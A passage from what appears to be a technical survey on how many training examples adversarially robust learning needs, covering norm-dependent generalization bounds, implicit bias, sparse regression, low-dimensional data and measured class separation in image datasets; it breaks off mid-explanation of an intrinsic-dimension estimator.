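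The Euclidean bound increases so much because a perturbation can be far longer than a sparse input. An input with ten non-zero entries has length √10 ≈ 3.2 in any dimension, while a change of 0.1 in every coordinate has length 10 when d = 10,000 and 100 when d is a million. Dense inputs have length √d, so the same perturbations increase the Euclidean bound by only 10%.

When the true weights are dense, limiting the ℓ1 norm doesn't remove the dependence on d. If all d weights are equal in size, ‖w*‖₁ = √d‖w*‖₂, so the adversary's terms in the two bounds are identical. The dependence is real, since the adversary lowers the true classifier's score by ε‖w*‖₁. The ℓ1 bound also has a larger standard term. With dense weights, 10-sparse inputs and d = 10,000, B is about 45,500 for the ℓ1 norm and 1,300 for the Euclidean norm.

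### The choice made by the training algorithm

Many training procedures don't explicitly limit any norm. If many classifiers fit the perturbed training examples, which one training finds depends on the algorithm's *implicit bias*. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers, adversarial training by gradient descent converges in direction to the classifier with the smallest Euclidean norm among those that give every perturbed training example a correct score of at least 1. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, converges to the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm. The theorem assumes exponential loss, infinitesimally small steps and a training set that some linear classifier can separate under attack.

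Rewriting the same classifier can change the bias too. In a *diagonal network*, each weight has the form w_i = a_i² − b_i², and gradient descent adjusts the a_i and b_i. The network can represent exactly the same linear classifiers. But gradient descent now favours a small sum of all a_i² and b_i², and for a given w the smallest possible sum is ‖w‖₁, which occurs when a_i or b_i is zero in every pair. It therefore favours a small ℓ1 norm. (The proof shows convergence to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the minimum, which need not be the minimum itself.)

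In simulations with dense weights and dense inputs, gradient descent, coordinate descent and the diagonal network generalized about equally well without an adversary. Under sup-norm attack with few training examples, the gap between training and test accuracy was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent than for the methods that favour a small ℓ1 norm. With four non-zero weights, those methods generalized better than gradient descent even without an adversary, and their advantage grew under attack. When the true weights were dense and the inputs very sparse, coordinate descent had no advantage over gradient descent even under attack, as the bounds predict.

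The difference also depends on the radius ε, because training against sup-norm attacks itself pushes gradient descent towards sparse weights. In the classifier with the smallest Euclidean norm that fits the perturbed examples, each weight w_j depends on a certain weighted average of the values y_i x_ij over the training examples. The weight is proportional to the amount by which the average's absolute value exceeds ε, and is exactly zero if it does not exceed ε. With few examples, the averages for many irrelevant coordinates exceed a small ε by chance, so those coordinates receive weight. A larger ε removes more of them, and at the largest radius that still allows separation, the choice of norm no longer matters.

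### When the bounds differ but the learners do not

A higher upper bound for the Euclidean norm does not prove that a learner using that norm needs more examples. Comparing the bounds can mislead, as it does for the earlier distribution with a concentrated signal, where ε = 0.5, d = 10,000, the first coordinate equals y, and each of the others is +0.01 or −0.01 at random.

Consider the classifier with the smallest Euclidean norm that fits a single perturbed example. Each unit of weight on a coordinate after the first raises the score by at most 0.01, but lets the adversary lower it by 0.5. The classifier therefore puts a weight of 2 on the first coordinate and none on the others, and its robust error is zero. Minimizing the ℓ1 norm gives the same classifier. Both learners need only one example, but the bound 2B/√n falls below 1 only after about 42,000 examples in the Euclidean case and about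 390 in the ℓ1 case, a difference of more than a factor of 100.

The lower bounds on Rademacher complexity don't resolve this. They show that some function in the class can fit random labels well under attack, not that the learner will choose a poor classifier on a particular distribution.

The bounds can also miss real differences. For dense weights and dense inputs, they gave the ℓ1 norm no advantage, yet the simulations found a gap of more than 20 points. Calculating the actual errors is more informative than comparing bounds. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2026) does this for independent Gaussian inputs, letting n and d grow in a fixed ratio. For sup-norm attacks, the radius shrinks like 1/√d so that the adversary's effect on the score stays comparable to the score. The learner minimizes the loss on perturbed examples plus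 a penalty on the size of the weights. In this limit, the robust error depends on only three properties of the learned weights: their overlap with the true weights, their average square and their average absolute value.

An ℓ1 penalty gave a lower robust error than a Euclidean one when the radius was large and examples were few, with each penalty tuned to its best strength. At n = d, the best exponent for the penalty fell gradually from 2 (the sum of squared weights) under the weakest attacks to 1 (the sum of absolute weights) under the strongest. Simulations with 1,000 coordinates matched the calculated errors.

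With very little data, however, the ℓ1 learner can have this advantage without classifying well, because it mainly avoids doing worse than a classifier that ignores its input. For example, suppose a classifier has learned nothing, so its score is independent of the label and its error without an adversary is 1/2. Suppose also that the inputs are standard Gaussian, with d = 10,000 and a radius of 0.01. If the classifier spreads its weight equally over all coordinates, the adversary can shift the score by one standard deviation, which raises the robust error to 84%. If it uses a single coordinate, the robust error is only 50.4%. Similarly, Vilucchio and colleagues found that as n/d approaches zero, the extra error caused by the adversary vanishes under the ℓ1 penalty but not under the others.

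They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST. The ℓ1 penalty again gave the lowest robust error, but only by fractions of a percentage point, since all errors were around 1% or lower.

### Adversarial training for sparse regression

Regression gives a clearer view of how sup-norm training finds sparse weights. Suppose that y = x·β* plus Gaussian noise, where only s of the d entries of β* are non-zero and there are fewer examples than coordinates. An adversary can shift the prediction x·β by up to ε‖β‖₁ in whichever direction increases the error. The worst-case squared error is therefore

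(|x·β − y| + ε‖β‖₁)² = (x·β − y)² + 2ε‖β‖₁|x·β − y| + ε²‖β‖₁².

The middle term penalizes the ℓ1 norm in proportion to the size of the error. The lasso, the standard method for sparse regression, adds a fixed multiple of ‖β‖₁ to the squared error, so the two methods are closely related.

Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, proved that adversarial training also matches the lasso's rate. Their result needs the *restricted eigenvalue condition*. Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the training inputs. With fewer examples than coordinates, Xv = 0 for some non-zero vectors v, so the data can't distinguish β* from β* + v. The condition rules this out for nearly sparse v. It requires a constant γ > 0 such that

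‖Xv‖₂ ≥ γ√n‖v‖₂

for every v that has at least a quarter of its ℓ1 norm on some set of s coordinates. Two identical columns in X violate the condition, because a vector with 1 in one of those positions, −1 in the other and 0 elsewhere gives Xv = 0.

Suppose the condition holds, each column of X has a mean square of at most 1, and the training radius is about 5.7√(ln d/n). Then, with high probability, the mean squared difference between the learned and true predictions is at most of order s·log d/n. No method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor for all s-sparse vectors. In a simulation with 500 coefficients, eight of them non-zero, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/n as the training set grew from 50 to 400 examples. At 400 examples, adversarial training estimated a true coefficient of 0.9 as 0.86 and one of 0.1 as 0.06, the slight shrinkage expected from an ℓ1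 penalty.

However, Xie and Huo's theorem bounds the error on the unperturbed training inputs, not the robust error, and its radius shrinks as the training set grows. If the radius stays fixed, the bound is of order ε²s however many examples there are. The result shows that sup-norm training at a suitable radius learns a sparse rule efficiently, which is only part of what robust learning at a given radius requires.

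They obtained a better bound when the non-zero coefficients fall into a few known groups, such as genes that act together. The adversary then has a Euclidean budget for each group instead of a limit on each coordinate. If g of L groups contain all the non-zero coefficients and these groups have m coordinates in total, the error is of order (m + g·log L)/n. For example, with 10,000 coordinates in groups of ten and 40 non-zero coefficients that fill four groups, m + g·ln L is about 68, while s·ln d is about 368. Even with its larger constant factor, the group bound is less than half the ordinary one.

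### From linear classifiers to networks

In a neural network, a sup-norm adversary can shift the input of a first-layer unit with weights w_j by at most ε‖w_j‖₁. If the network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and combines their outputs with weights u_j, its score therefore changes by at most ε times the sum of |u_j|·‖w_j‖₁. The true change may be much smaller, because the worst perturbation for one unit is usually not the worst for the others.

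Many standard bounds for networks instead assume a limit on each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. This still allows a unit to spread its weight over all coordinates. For ReLU networks without an adversary, a known bound based on the norms of the weight matrices depends only logarithmically on the dimension. Yin and colleagues showed that under sup-norm attack, the class of networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most r has complexity at least of order rε√(d/n).

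They also proved an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer in which the adversary's term does not depend explicitly on d. The term is proportional to the product of ε/√n, the sum of the absolute weights in the first layer, and a norm of the second layer's weights. The bound applies to a computable substitute that is never below the true worst-case loss but can be well above it. If the substitute is large on the training set, the guarantee is weak even when the network is robust. The sum of absolute weights runs over all hidden units, so it can grow with the width of the network.

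Awasthi and colleagues bounded the complexity of the actual worst-case scores, but even with an ℓ1 limit on each hidden unit's weights, their bound contains the factor 1 + √(d(h + 1)·ln 36), where h is the number of hidden units. For 784 pixels and 100 units, this factor is about 534. If all the norms in the bound equal 1, the bound falls below 1 only with more than 285,000 examples, several times the size of MNIST. Another of their bounds replaces this factor with quantities that depend on the data, but it does not cover sup-norm attacks.

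Experiments give some support for ℓ1 penalties. Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers adversarially on random sets of 1,000 MNIST images, with ten runs for each setting. A stronger ℓ1 penalty reduced the gap between robust training error and robust test error, both for these classifiers and for a four-layer convolutional network trained on all of MNIST. But a smaller gap does not guarantee a lower test error, since a strong penalty can also narrow the gap by raising the training error.

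Another experiment varied the number of pixels while keeping each image's Euclidean length the same. It quadrupled the number by replacing each pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2. The difference between training and test error grew with the number of pixels, which agrees with the theory, but adding pixels this way also strengthens the attack. For a linear classifier that gives the four copies equal weights, a perturbation of ε in the enlarged image has the same effect as one of 2ε in the original.

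The training algorithm also affects robust generalization in networks, but the theory for linear models can't be relied on to predict which algorithm will do better there. Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss. In linear models, sign descent favours a small largest weight, which tends to spread weight over many coordinates and so should make it do badly against sup-norm attacks. In networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart at radius 0.2, its robust test accuracy was on average 4.11 points higher than that of gradient descent, although both algorithms reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set. In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, gradient descent did better, and its lead was greatest with few examples and large radii.

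The linear theory also suggests how pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero, might help. If a first-layer unit keeps s of its d weights and the same Euclidean length, its largest possible ℓ1 norm (the sum of its absolute weights) falls by a factor of √(d/s). Removing 90% of the weights lowers this maximum by a factor of about 3.2. The actual ℓ1 norm may fall by much less, since the removed weights may have been small and the remaining ones may grow during further training. A unit's ℓ1 norm is therefore a more direct guide to its sensitivity to sup-norm attacks than its number of zero weights.

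## Data on or near a low-dimensional surface

Sparse weights simplify a problem by leaving most coordinates unused, but a problem can also have few dimensions when every coordinate matters. For example, dimming the lamp in a scene changes every pixel of a photograph, but one number describes the change. This structure can allow robust learning with almost as few samples as standard learning. It can also make a trained classifier easier to fool, because examples on a low-dimensional surface do not determine how the classifier behaves away from it.

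### Three kinds of low dimension

"Low-dimensional" can describe the inputs, the process that generates them, or the labels:

- Confined data: every input lies on a surface of intrinsic dimension k inside the d-dimensional space. A flat surface through the origin is a subspace, and a smooth surface that may curve is a manifold.
- Latent variables: a fixed map turns k hidden numbers into the d coordinates of an input. The inputs again lie on a surface, and the map determines how strongly each hidden number affects the coordinates.
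- Few relevant directions: the inputs fill all d dimensions, but the label depends only on k weighted sums of the coordinates. Statisticians call this a multi-index model, or a single-index model if k = 1.

If the data lie on a surface, a perturbation along it produces another input that the data could contain, such as the same digit in slightly different handwriting, and nearby training examples give information about its label. If the perturbation leaves the surface, it produces an input unlike any in the data, such as a digit with faint specks in the background. A multi-index model has directions that are irrelevant to the label, but no surface for a perturbation to leave.

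### Labels that depend on few directions

Finding the relevant directions of a multi-index model is an old problem in statistics. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, note that researchers now also use it to study whether neural networks discover low-dimensional structure by themselves. Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, proved that the directions needed for standard learning are also the best for learning that is robust to Euclidean perturbations.

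They considered regression, where a predictor f estimates a number y from an input x. The robust risk of f is the average of its worst squared error, (f(x + δ) − y)², over all perturbations δ of length at most ε. Let z be the k relevant weighted sums, and assume that y and z are jointly independent of the rest of the input. For any f, let h(z) be the average of f over the irrelevant directions. Then the robust risk of h is no higher than that of f, for the following reasons.

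1. Restrict the adversary to perturbations within the relevant directions, and make it choose them knowing only z and y. Both restrictions can only lower the robust risk of f.
2. For fixed z, y and δ, the average squared error of f over the irrelevant directions is at least the squared error of its average prediction. By independence, that average prediction is h at the shifted z. So f does at least as badly as h against the restricted adversary.
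3. The full adversary can't harm h any more than the restricted one. Since h ignores the irrelevant directions, only the part of δ within the relevant ones matters, and that part is never longer than δ itself.

The algorithm trains a network with one hidden layer in two phases. The first phase uses ordinary training to find the relevant directions, which become the weights of the hidden units. The second phase fixes these weights, gives the units random offsets, and trains only the output weights, using adversarial training.

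The number of examples for the second phase depends on the radius and the target error but not on d, so in high dimension the first phase needs most of the examples. For standard Gaussian inputs and a label that is a polynomial of one weighted sum plus noise, the first phase takes on the order of d examples, up to logarithmic factors. For polynomials of several sums, the method used takes on the order of d² examples, under a condition on the polynomial's curvature. Other rules can need higher powers of d, but standard learning by the same methods needs them too. A stronger adversary may require more accurate directions, which multiplies part of the number of examples in the first phase by a factor that depends on the radius but not on d.

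The number of examples needed in the second phase can be very large even though it does not depend on d. To bring the robust risk within a tolerance t of that of the best polynomial predictor of fixed degree, the second phase needs on the order of 1/t² examples in the most favourable case. For a much broader class of predictors, the proven bound is at least of order 1/t¹² even when k = 1, which is on the order of 10¹² examples for t = 0.1. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues expect that a more careful analysis could improve the dependence on t.

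In simulations with 100 coordinates and one relevant direction, adversarially training all layers from a random start gave a higher robust test error than starting from directions found by standard training. Every training step used new examples, so a shortage of data does not explain the difference. The order of the two phases mattered in the simulations as well as in the proof.

### Other norms and dependent inputs

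The third step of the proof fails for sup-norm attacks. Suppose y = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, with standard Gaussian inputs. An adversary restricted to the relevant direction can shift this sum by at most 1.25ε, because the change in x₁ reaches the limit ε first. An adversary that can shift both coordinates by the full ε can change the sum by 1.4ε. The best direction can also change. At ε = 0.7, the linear predictor with the lowest robust risk is about 0.47x₁ + 0.27x₂, which gives x₁ more weight relative to x₂ than y does. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues leave open which low-dimensional projection is best under sup-norm attack.

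Independence is also necessary. Suppose y = x₁ and x₂ is nearly a copy of x₁. A standard learner needs only x₁, but the average of x₁ and x₂ predicts y almost as well. A Euclidean adversary can shift that average by at most 0.71ε, whereas it can shift x₁ by ε.

The choice of norm matters greatly in the two-Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. This is a single-index model, because the probability of a positive label depends only on θ·x and the noise in all other directions is independent. In the earlier example with d = 10,000 and σ = 5, a Euclidean adversary of radius 0.5 raises the one-example classifier's error only from 0.004% to 0.007%. A sup-norm adversary of the same radius can make perturbations of Euclidean length up to 50, and it makes nearly every answer wrong. The √d gap therefore arises even though the label depends on a single direction.

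### Data generated from latent variables

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, studied a latent-variable model with inputs x = φ(Wz), where z holds k hidden Gaussian values whose mean depends on the class, W is a d-by-k matrix, and φ is an increasing function applied to each coordinate. They asked how much higher the robust error of the most accurate possible classifier is than its standard error.

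The answer depends on the smallest factor by which W stretches any hidden vector, written σ_min. If φ leaves its input unchanged, a Euclidean perturbation of length ε has the same effect on this classifier as a shift of at most ε/σ_min in the hidden values. For perturbations in an ℓp norm with p ≥ 2, Javanmard and Mehrabi proved that the difference between the two errors vanishes as d grows if

ε · d^(1/2 − 1/p) / σ_min → 0.

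In the main example, every row of W has length 1 and W stretches all hidden vectors equally, so σ_min = √(d/k), and the condition for Euclidean attacks is that ε is small compared with √(d/k). Suppose the class means of the hidden values lie at distance 2 from the origin and ε = 1. The classifier's standard error is then 2.3%, and its robust error is 15.9% at d/k = 1, 6.7% at d/k = 4, 2.9% at d/k = 100, and almost exactly 2.3% at d/k = 10,000. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness shrinks as d/k grows because more input coordinates carry information about each hidden value, while the adversary's total budget stays the same.

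A sup-norm adversary's total budget grows with the number of coordinates. In the same example, the condition becomes ε√k → 0, which no longer depends on d. If k = 1 and every coordinate equals the hidden value up to sign, an adversary with ε = 1 can shift all the coordinates together. The lowest possible robust error is then 15.9% for every d.

Even when data lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, an accurate classifier may not be robust. Javanmard and Mehrabi showed that a classifier using only the first coordinate has a robust error well above its standard error, however large d becomes. In the example with copies, its standard error is 2.3%, the lowest possible, but its robust error under a Euclidean attack of radius 1 stays at 15.9%.

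These results concern achievable error, but one of the theorems also has a consequence for sample size. It covers linear classifiers trained adversarially against Euclidean perturbations when φ leaves its input unchanged. Such training lowers each example's score by ε times the length of the weight vector. Any part of the weights perpendicular to the data adds length without helping to fit the examples, so the solution has no such part. In the main example, with equally common classes, a linear classifier without a perpendicular part has robust error at most about 0.4ε√(k/d) above its standard error. This bound holds for any number of training examples, so when d/k is large, a classifier trained on enough examples to be accurate is nearly as accurate under perturbation. The theorem does not give the number of examples needed for accuracy.

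### Covering a surface instead of a cube

If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space, k replaces d in the exponent of the covering bound for nearest neighbours on separated classes, and the bound is multiplied by a factor that depends on the surface's area and curvature. Suppose the data lie on a ten-dimensional face of the unit cube in 3,072 dimensions. Then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells of side 1/2 cover the data, and Prach and Lampert's bound gives about 38,000 examples, instead of 10⁹²⁶ for the whole cube.

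The nearest-neighbour argument also covers perturbations that leave the surface. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out that the inputs the adversary can reach form a tube of full dimension d around the surface. But the cells have to cover only the data, because the argument compares distances in the full space.

The saving in samples requires a learner that, like nearest neighbours, extends its labels sensibly into the empty space around the surface. Networks trained by gradient descent are not guaranteed to do this.

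### A line of data, in the plane and in d dimensions

Suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis of the plane, with positive examples spread evenly between 1 and 2 and negative ones between −1 and −2. A linear classifier predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Since x₂ is zero in every example, w₂ has no effect on the training loss, and gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. If training ends with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, the classifier labels all the data correctly, but moving the point (1, 0) down by just over 1/3 changes its label. With a vertical boundary through the origin, no perturbation shorter than 1 would change the label of any example.

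In d dimensions, x₂ to x_d are zero, so their d − 1 weights keep their starting values. A common initialization draws each weight at random with variance 1/d. The vector of untrained weights then has a Euclidean length of about 1, but the weights' absolute values add up to about 0.8√d. The table shows the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier at x₁ = 1 when it is trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss with a learning rate of 0.1.

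| Training steps | w₁ | Euclidean | Sup-norm, d = 100 | Sup-norm, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 20 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| about 5,000 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.059 |
| about 4 × 10³⁷ | 80 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

A classifier that used only x₁ would score 1 in every column. More examples would not help, because every example has zeros in the same places.

The Euclidean problem is worse when inputs have large norm. If the examples lie near ±100 instead of ±1, w₁ = 0.05 is enough for a score of 5. A perturbation of length 5 then changes the label, although the two classes are 200 apart.

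In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved that the same thing happens in networks with one hidden layer when the data lie in a subspace and gradient descent trains only the first layer. Each update to a hidden unit's weights is a combination of training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace never changes. With high probability, the part of the network score's gradient perpendicular to the subspace has length at least √(aℓ/2d), where a is the share of hidden units that are active and ℓ = d − k is the number of perpendicular dimensions. If half the units are active and k is much smaller than d, the bound is about 0.5.

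A steep gradient at one point does not prove that a small perturbation changes the label, since the score may level off. A second theorem shows that such a perturbation exists, with a length of the same order as the score if ℓ is a constant fraction of d and enough units are active. Its direction is the same for all inputs with the same predicted label. For typical inputs of length √d, the score of the least confidently classified training examples grows only like a power of log d, so the perturbation is short compared with the input. Unlike the gradient bound, this theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), where m is the number of hidden units. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, it covers networks of at most eight hidden units.

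### When the classes sit slightly off the surface

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that this vulnerability disappears if training continues until the weights converge in direction. This is true in the line example, but convergence can take an infeasible number of steps. Under a sup-norm attack with d = 10,000, 10³⁷ steps recover only half of the available robustness.

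They describe another source of vulnerability that remains after training converges. In their model, the data form clusters, and a small random shift moves each cluster off the common subspace. The shift is the same for every example in a cluster, so it carries information about the label, and a fully trained network uses that information.

The line example can be changed to show the effect. Let each of the other coordinates equal +0.01 or −0.01 in a fixed pattern in positive examples, with the signs reversed in negative ones. With d = 10,000, the maximum-margin classifier gives x₁ a weight of 1 and every other coordinate a weight of ±0.01. A sup-norm perturbation of 0.02 can change its prediction, while a classifier that used only x₁ would withstand any perturbation below 1. The maximum-margin classifier is more robust to Euclidean perturbations, withstanding lengths up to 1.41.

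The theorem of Haldar and colleagues has the same pattern. If the number of clusters is fixed and the shifts are as large as the theorem's assumptions allow, the sup-norm perturbation needed to leave the surface and change the label is at most of order √(k·log d/d), which goes to zero as d grows. Their bound for sup-norm perturbations along the surface does not shrink in this way. In the Euclidean norm, the two bounds are of the same order.

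Adding a border of uniform grey pixels to MNIST images adds dimensions but no information. In experiments, networks trained on images with wider borders were easier to fool. As the border widened, the size of the Euclidean perturbation needed to fool them fell at first and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. Networks trained to tell dogs from churches in photographs of 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side were about 99% accurate at every resolution. The estimated intrinsic dimension of the photographs hardly changed, but robustness to sup-norm attacks fell as the resolution rose.

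The border experiment is stronger evidence than the resolution experiment because it includes Euclidean attacks, whose maximum length does not grow with the number of pixels. In the resolution experiment, the Euclidean length of a sup-norm perturbation of fixed radius can be five times as large at 320 pixels per side as at 64, so part of the loss comes from a stronger attack.

### Removing the vulnerability

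Melamed and colleagues suggest two remedies that shrink the untrained weights. Training can start from smaller random weights, or it can include a penalty on the squared weights, which multiplies each untrained weight by a factor slightly below 1 at every step. In the line example with d = 10,000, a penalty of 0.005 times the sum of squared weights reduces the untrained weights to 0.7% of their starting size after 5,000 steps and limits w₁ to about 2.7. The sup-norm perturbation needed at x₁ = 1 rises from 0.059 to about 0.84.

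In an experiment with seven points on a line in the plane, both remedies moved the decision boundary much farther from the data. On MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights increased the size of the perturbation off the subspace needed to change the classification, but had almost no effect on the size needed within it.

Neither remedy solves the problem of shifted clusters. The maximum-margin classifier already has the smallest Euclidean norm among classifiers with the same scores, so a penalty on squared weights does not remove its small weights. In simulations by Haldar and colleagues, smaller initial weights and weight penalties improved robustness only slightly. A penalty on absolute weights would work in the modified line example because it would put all the weight on x₁.

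A more direct method is to replace every input by the closest point of the subspace, which removes any perturbation perpendicular to it. The remaining perturbation lies along the subspace, and its Euclidean length is no greater than the original's. But projection can enlarge sup-norm perturbations. For example, the subspace could be a line whose direction vector has half of its squared length in the first coordinate and the rest spread evenly over 9,999 others. An adversary who shifts every coordinate of an input by ε can then move the projected point by about 50ε in the first coordinate.

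Without noise, k examples in general position determine a subspace of dimension k, whatever the value of d, so the line example needs only one. With noise, the number of examples needed depends on d. Suppose that every coordinate has independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 and that the learner estimates the line's direction by averaging examples multiplied by their labels. When d = 10,000, reaching 1% error on the hardest inputs, those at ±1, takes about 3 examples without an attack and about 52 under a Euclidean attack of radius 0.5. Both numbers are proportional to d when they are large, so their ratio stays at about 20 as d grows. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, one example is enough in both cases.

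Curved surfaces are harder because the learner has to estimate a different tangent direction in every region. If the learner assumes only that the surface is smooth, the number of examples can again grow exponentially with k. Melamed and colleagues mention several defences that project inputs onto a learned model of the data.

Adversarial training avoids estimating the surface because it trains on perturbed inputs that lie off it. Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training needs more data because these inputs fill all d dimensions, so a representative sample of them would have to be much larger. This argument is incomplete because the learner knows the perturbation sets and can generate perturbed inputs itself, so it needs new examples only to learn about other parts of the surface. In the linear model of Javanmard and Mehrabi, adversarial training removes the perpendicular weights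 at any sample size.

None of these methods helps against perturbations along the surface. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) rejects off-surface directions as a full explanation of adversarial examples because they are also common on the surface. It proposes measuring the dimension of a network's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs that the network confidently assigns to a class, and reports that this dimension correlates with robustness. In the line example, that set has all d dimensions even though the data have only one.

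### How large a network must be

Even with enough examples, a network can be robust only if it is large enough to represent a robust classifier. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a ReLU network needs at most N·d weights, up to logarithmic factors, to classify N separated d-dimensional training examples robustly. It can need exponentially many weights to be robust on new examples.

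Their lower bound holds even when the classes are r-separated and a linear classifier has zero standard error. The proof uses the same technique as Prach and Lampert's later construction, but with points on a grid instead of binary features, so a robust network must reproduce an arbitrary labelling of the grid. The VC dimension of ReLU networks grows only polynomially with their size, so some labellings require at least on the order of (2r)^(−(d−1)/6) weights for a low robust error. With r = 0.05 and d = 3,072, this is about 10⁵¹¹. The bound applies to any attack radius below r.

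If the data lie on a suitably regular k-dimensional manifold, the exponent in the upper bound is proportional to k·log d instead of d. A corresponding lower bound grows exponentially with k when r is small enough. With k = 30 and d = 3,072, this lower bound exceeds a constant only when r is below about 0.05. Low intrinsic dimension can make the required network much smaller, but the upper bound covers only perturbations that stay on the manifold, not the off-surface perturbations in the line example.

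Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, compared the network sizes needed for two kinds of robustness to explain why adversarially trained networks are often robust on their training sets but not on new examples. They start from an accurate but fragile network of moderate size. For each training example, they add a small correction that gives the right label throughout its perturbation set. The corrections take about N·d extra weights and make the network robust on the training set, but it remains accurate and fragile on new data. A network that is robust on new data can need exponentially many weights under the same assumptions.

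Li and Li also proved that adversarial training converges to this kind of solution in a simplified model of images made of patches. The CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues behaved similarly. But the exponential lower bound applies to the hardest labelling rules, so it does not show that CIFAR-10 requires a network too large to build.

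## Whether image datasets have these properties

Each theorem so far assumes some property of the data, such as two-valued features, distance between classes, low intrinsic dimension or sparse weights. The thresholding experiments covered two-valued features, which MNIST nearly has and CIFAR-10 lacks. Researchers have measured some of the other properties on image datasets and tested how much robust accuracy improves with more training images.

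### Distances between classes

Yang and colleagues searched four datasets for the closest pair of images with different labels, using sup-norm distance. A perfectly robust classifier can exist only if such pairs are more than 2ε apart. One of the four datasets, Restricted ImageNet, consists of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes.

| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair between test and training sets | Closest training pair after random relabelling |
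|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0 |

With the true labels, the closest pair of differently labelled images is more than 2ε apart in every dataset once a few bad examples are removed. The distance is 1.5 times 2ε in SVHN and 18 times 2ε in Restricted ImageNet. In MNIST, the separation exceeds 2ε even at the larger radius of ε = 0.3. The examples removed from SVHN were three of its 73,257 training images: two copies of one image with different labels, and one very noisy image. Those removed from Restricted ImageNet were two noisy images and three photographs that each appeared twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog.

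The last column comes from a control experiment in which Yang and colleagues gave every image a random label. This reduced the distance between the closest images with different labels, which they take as a sign that images of the same class resemble each other more. But the randomly labelled versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 are still separated by more than 2ε. No learner can predict random labels on new images, so a separation of more than 2ε is little evidence that the classes are easy to learn. Any few tens of thousands of photographs are likely to be far apart in a space with thousands of dimensions, whatever their labels.

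A finite sample also can't prove that the underlying classes are separated, because separation concerns every image that could occur. Suppose there were 10¹² equally likely images, grouped into pairs whose two images had different labels and were less than 2ε apart. Any classifier would then make a robust error on at least one image of each pair, so its robust error would be at least 1/2. But a random sample of 60,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10, would have only about a 0.2% chance of containing both images of any pair, so the measured distances would almost certainly look as good as they do now.

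Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They argue that close pairs, if they exist, are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high robust accuracy on those sets should still be possible. To show that ordinary networks can represent a classifier this robust, they trained some with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network labelled 100% of test images correctly without an attack and 99.99% under attack. Human vision is better evidence that the classes themselves are separated, since people's answers don't change when pixel values shift by 8/255.

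Networks trained adversarially without the test images did much worse, and the amount of separation does not predict how much worse:

| Dataset | Closest training pair ÷ 2ε | Robust accuracy on test images | Drop from training to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.7 | 97.2% | 2.7 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 | 43.5% | 49.9 points |
| SVHN | 1.5 | 54.2% | 25.7 points |
| Restricted ImageNet | 18 | 82.3% | 8.2 points |

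MNIST and CIFAR-10 have almost the same separation relative to the attack, but the drop is 18 times as large on CIFAR-10. SVHN has the least separation, but its drop is only half of CIFAR-10's. Part of the drop comes from the training method. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to the method that had been most robust on CIFAR-10. The drop shrank from 43 to 26 points, but robust test accuracy rose only from 48.6% to 52.3%.

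Across a wider range of datasets, models do tend to be more vulnerable when the classes are closer together. In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) compared four natural-image datasets with seven sets of medical scans. They measured "label sharpness", which for two classes is one divided by the smallest Euclidean distance between differently labelled images in a sample of 1,000. Label sharpness was about 2.5 times as high for the medical scans, where a small tumour can change the label of an otherwise similar image.

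They then trained six ordinary networks on each dataset and attacked them with a single gradient step. The attack increased the loss more on datasets with sharper labels, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.77 depending on the network and the radius. These networks had no adversarial training, so the experiment gives no information about how many examples robust learning needs.

### Estimating intrinsic dimension

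The usual estimator of intrinsic dimension relies on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a surface of dimension k, the number of data points within a small distance t of a given point grows like t^k. Let T_1, ..., T_m be the distances from an image to its m nearest neighbours. If the data are spread evenly nearby, the values (T_j/T_m)^k for j < m behave like random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average of −ln u for such a number u is 1, so the average of ln(T_m/T_j) is about 1/k. The estimator computes this average over all images and inverts it:

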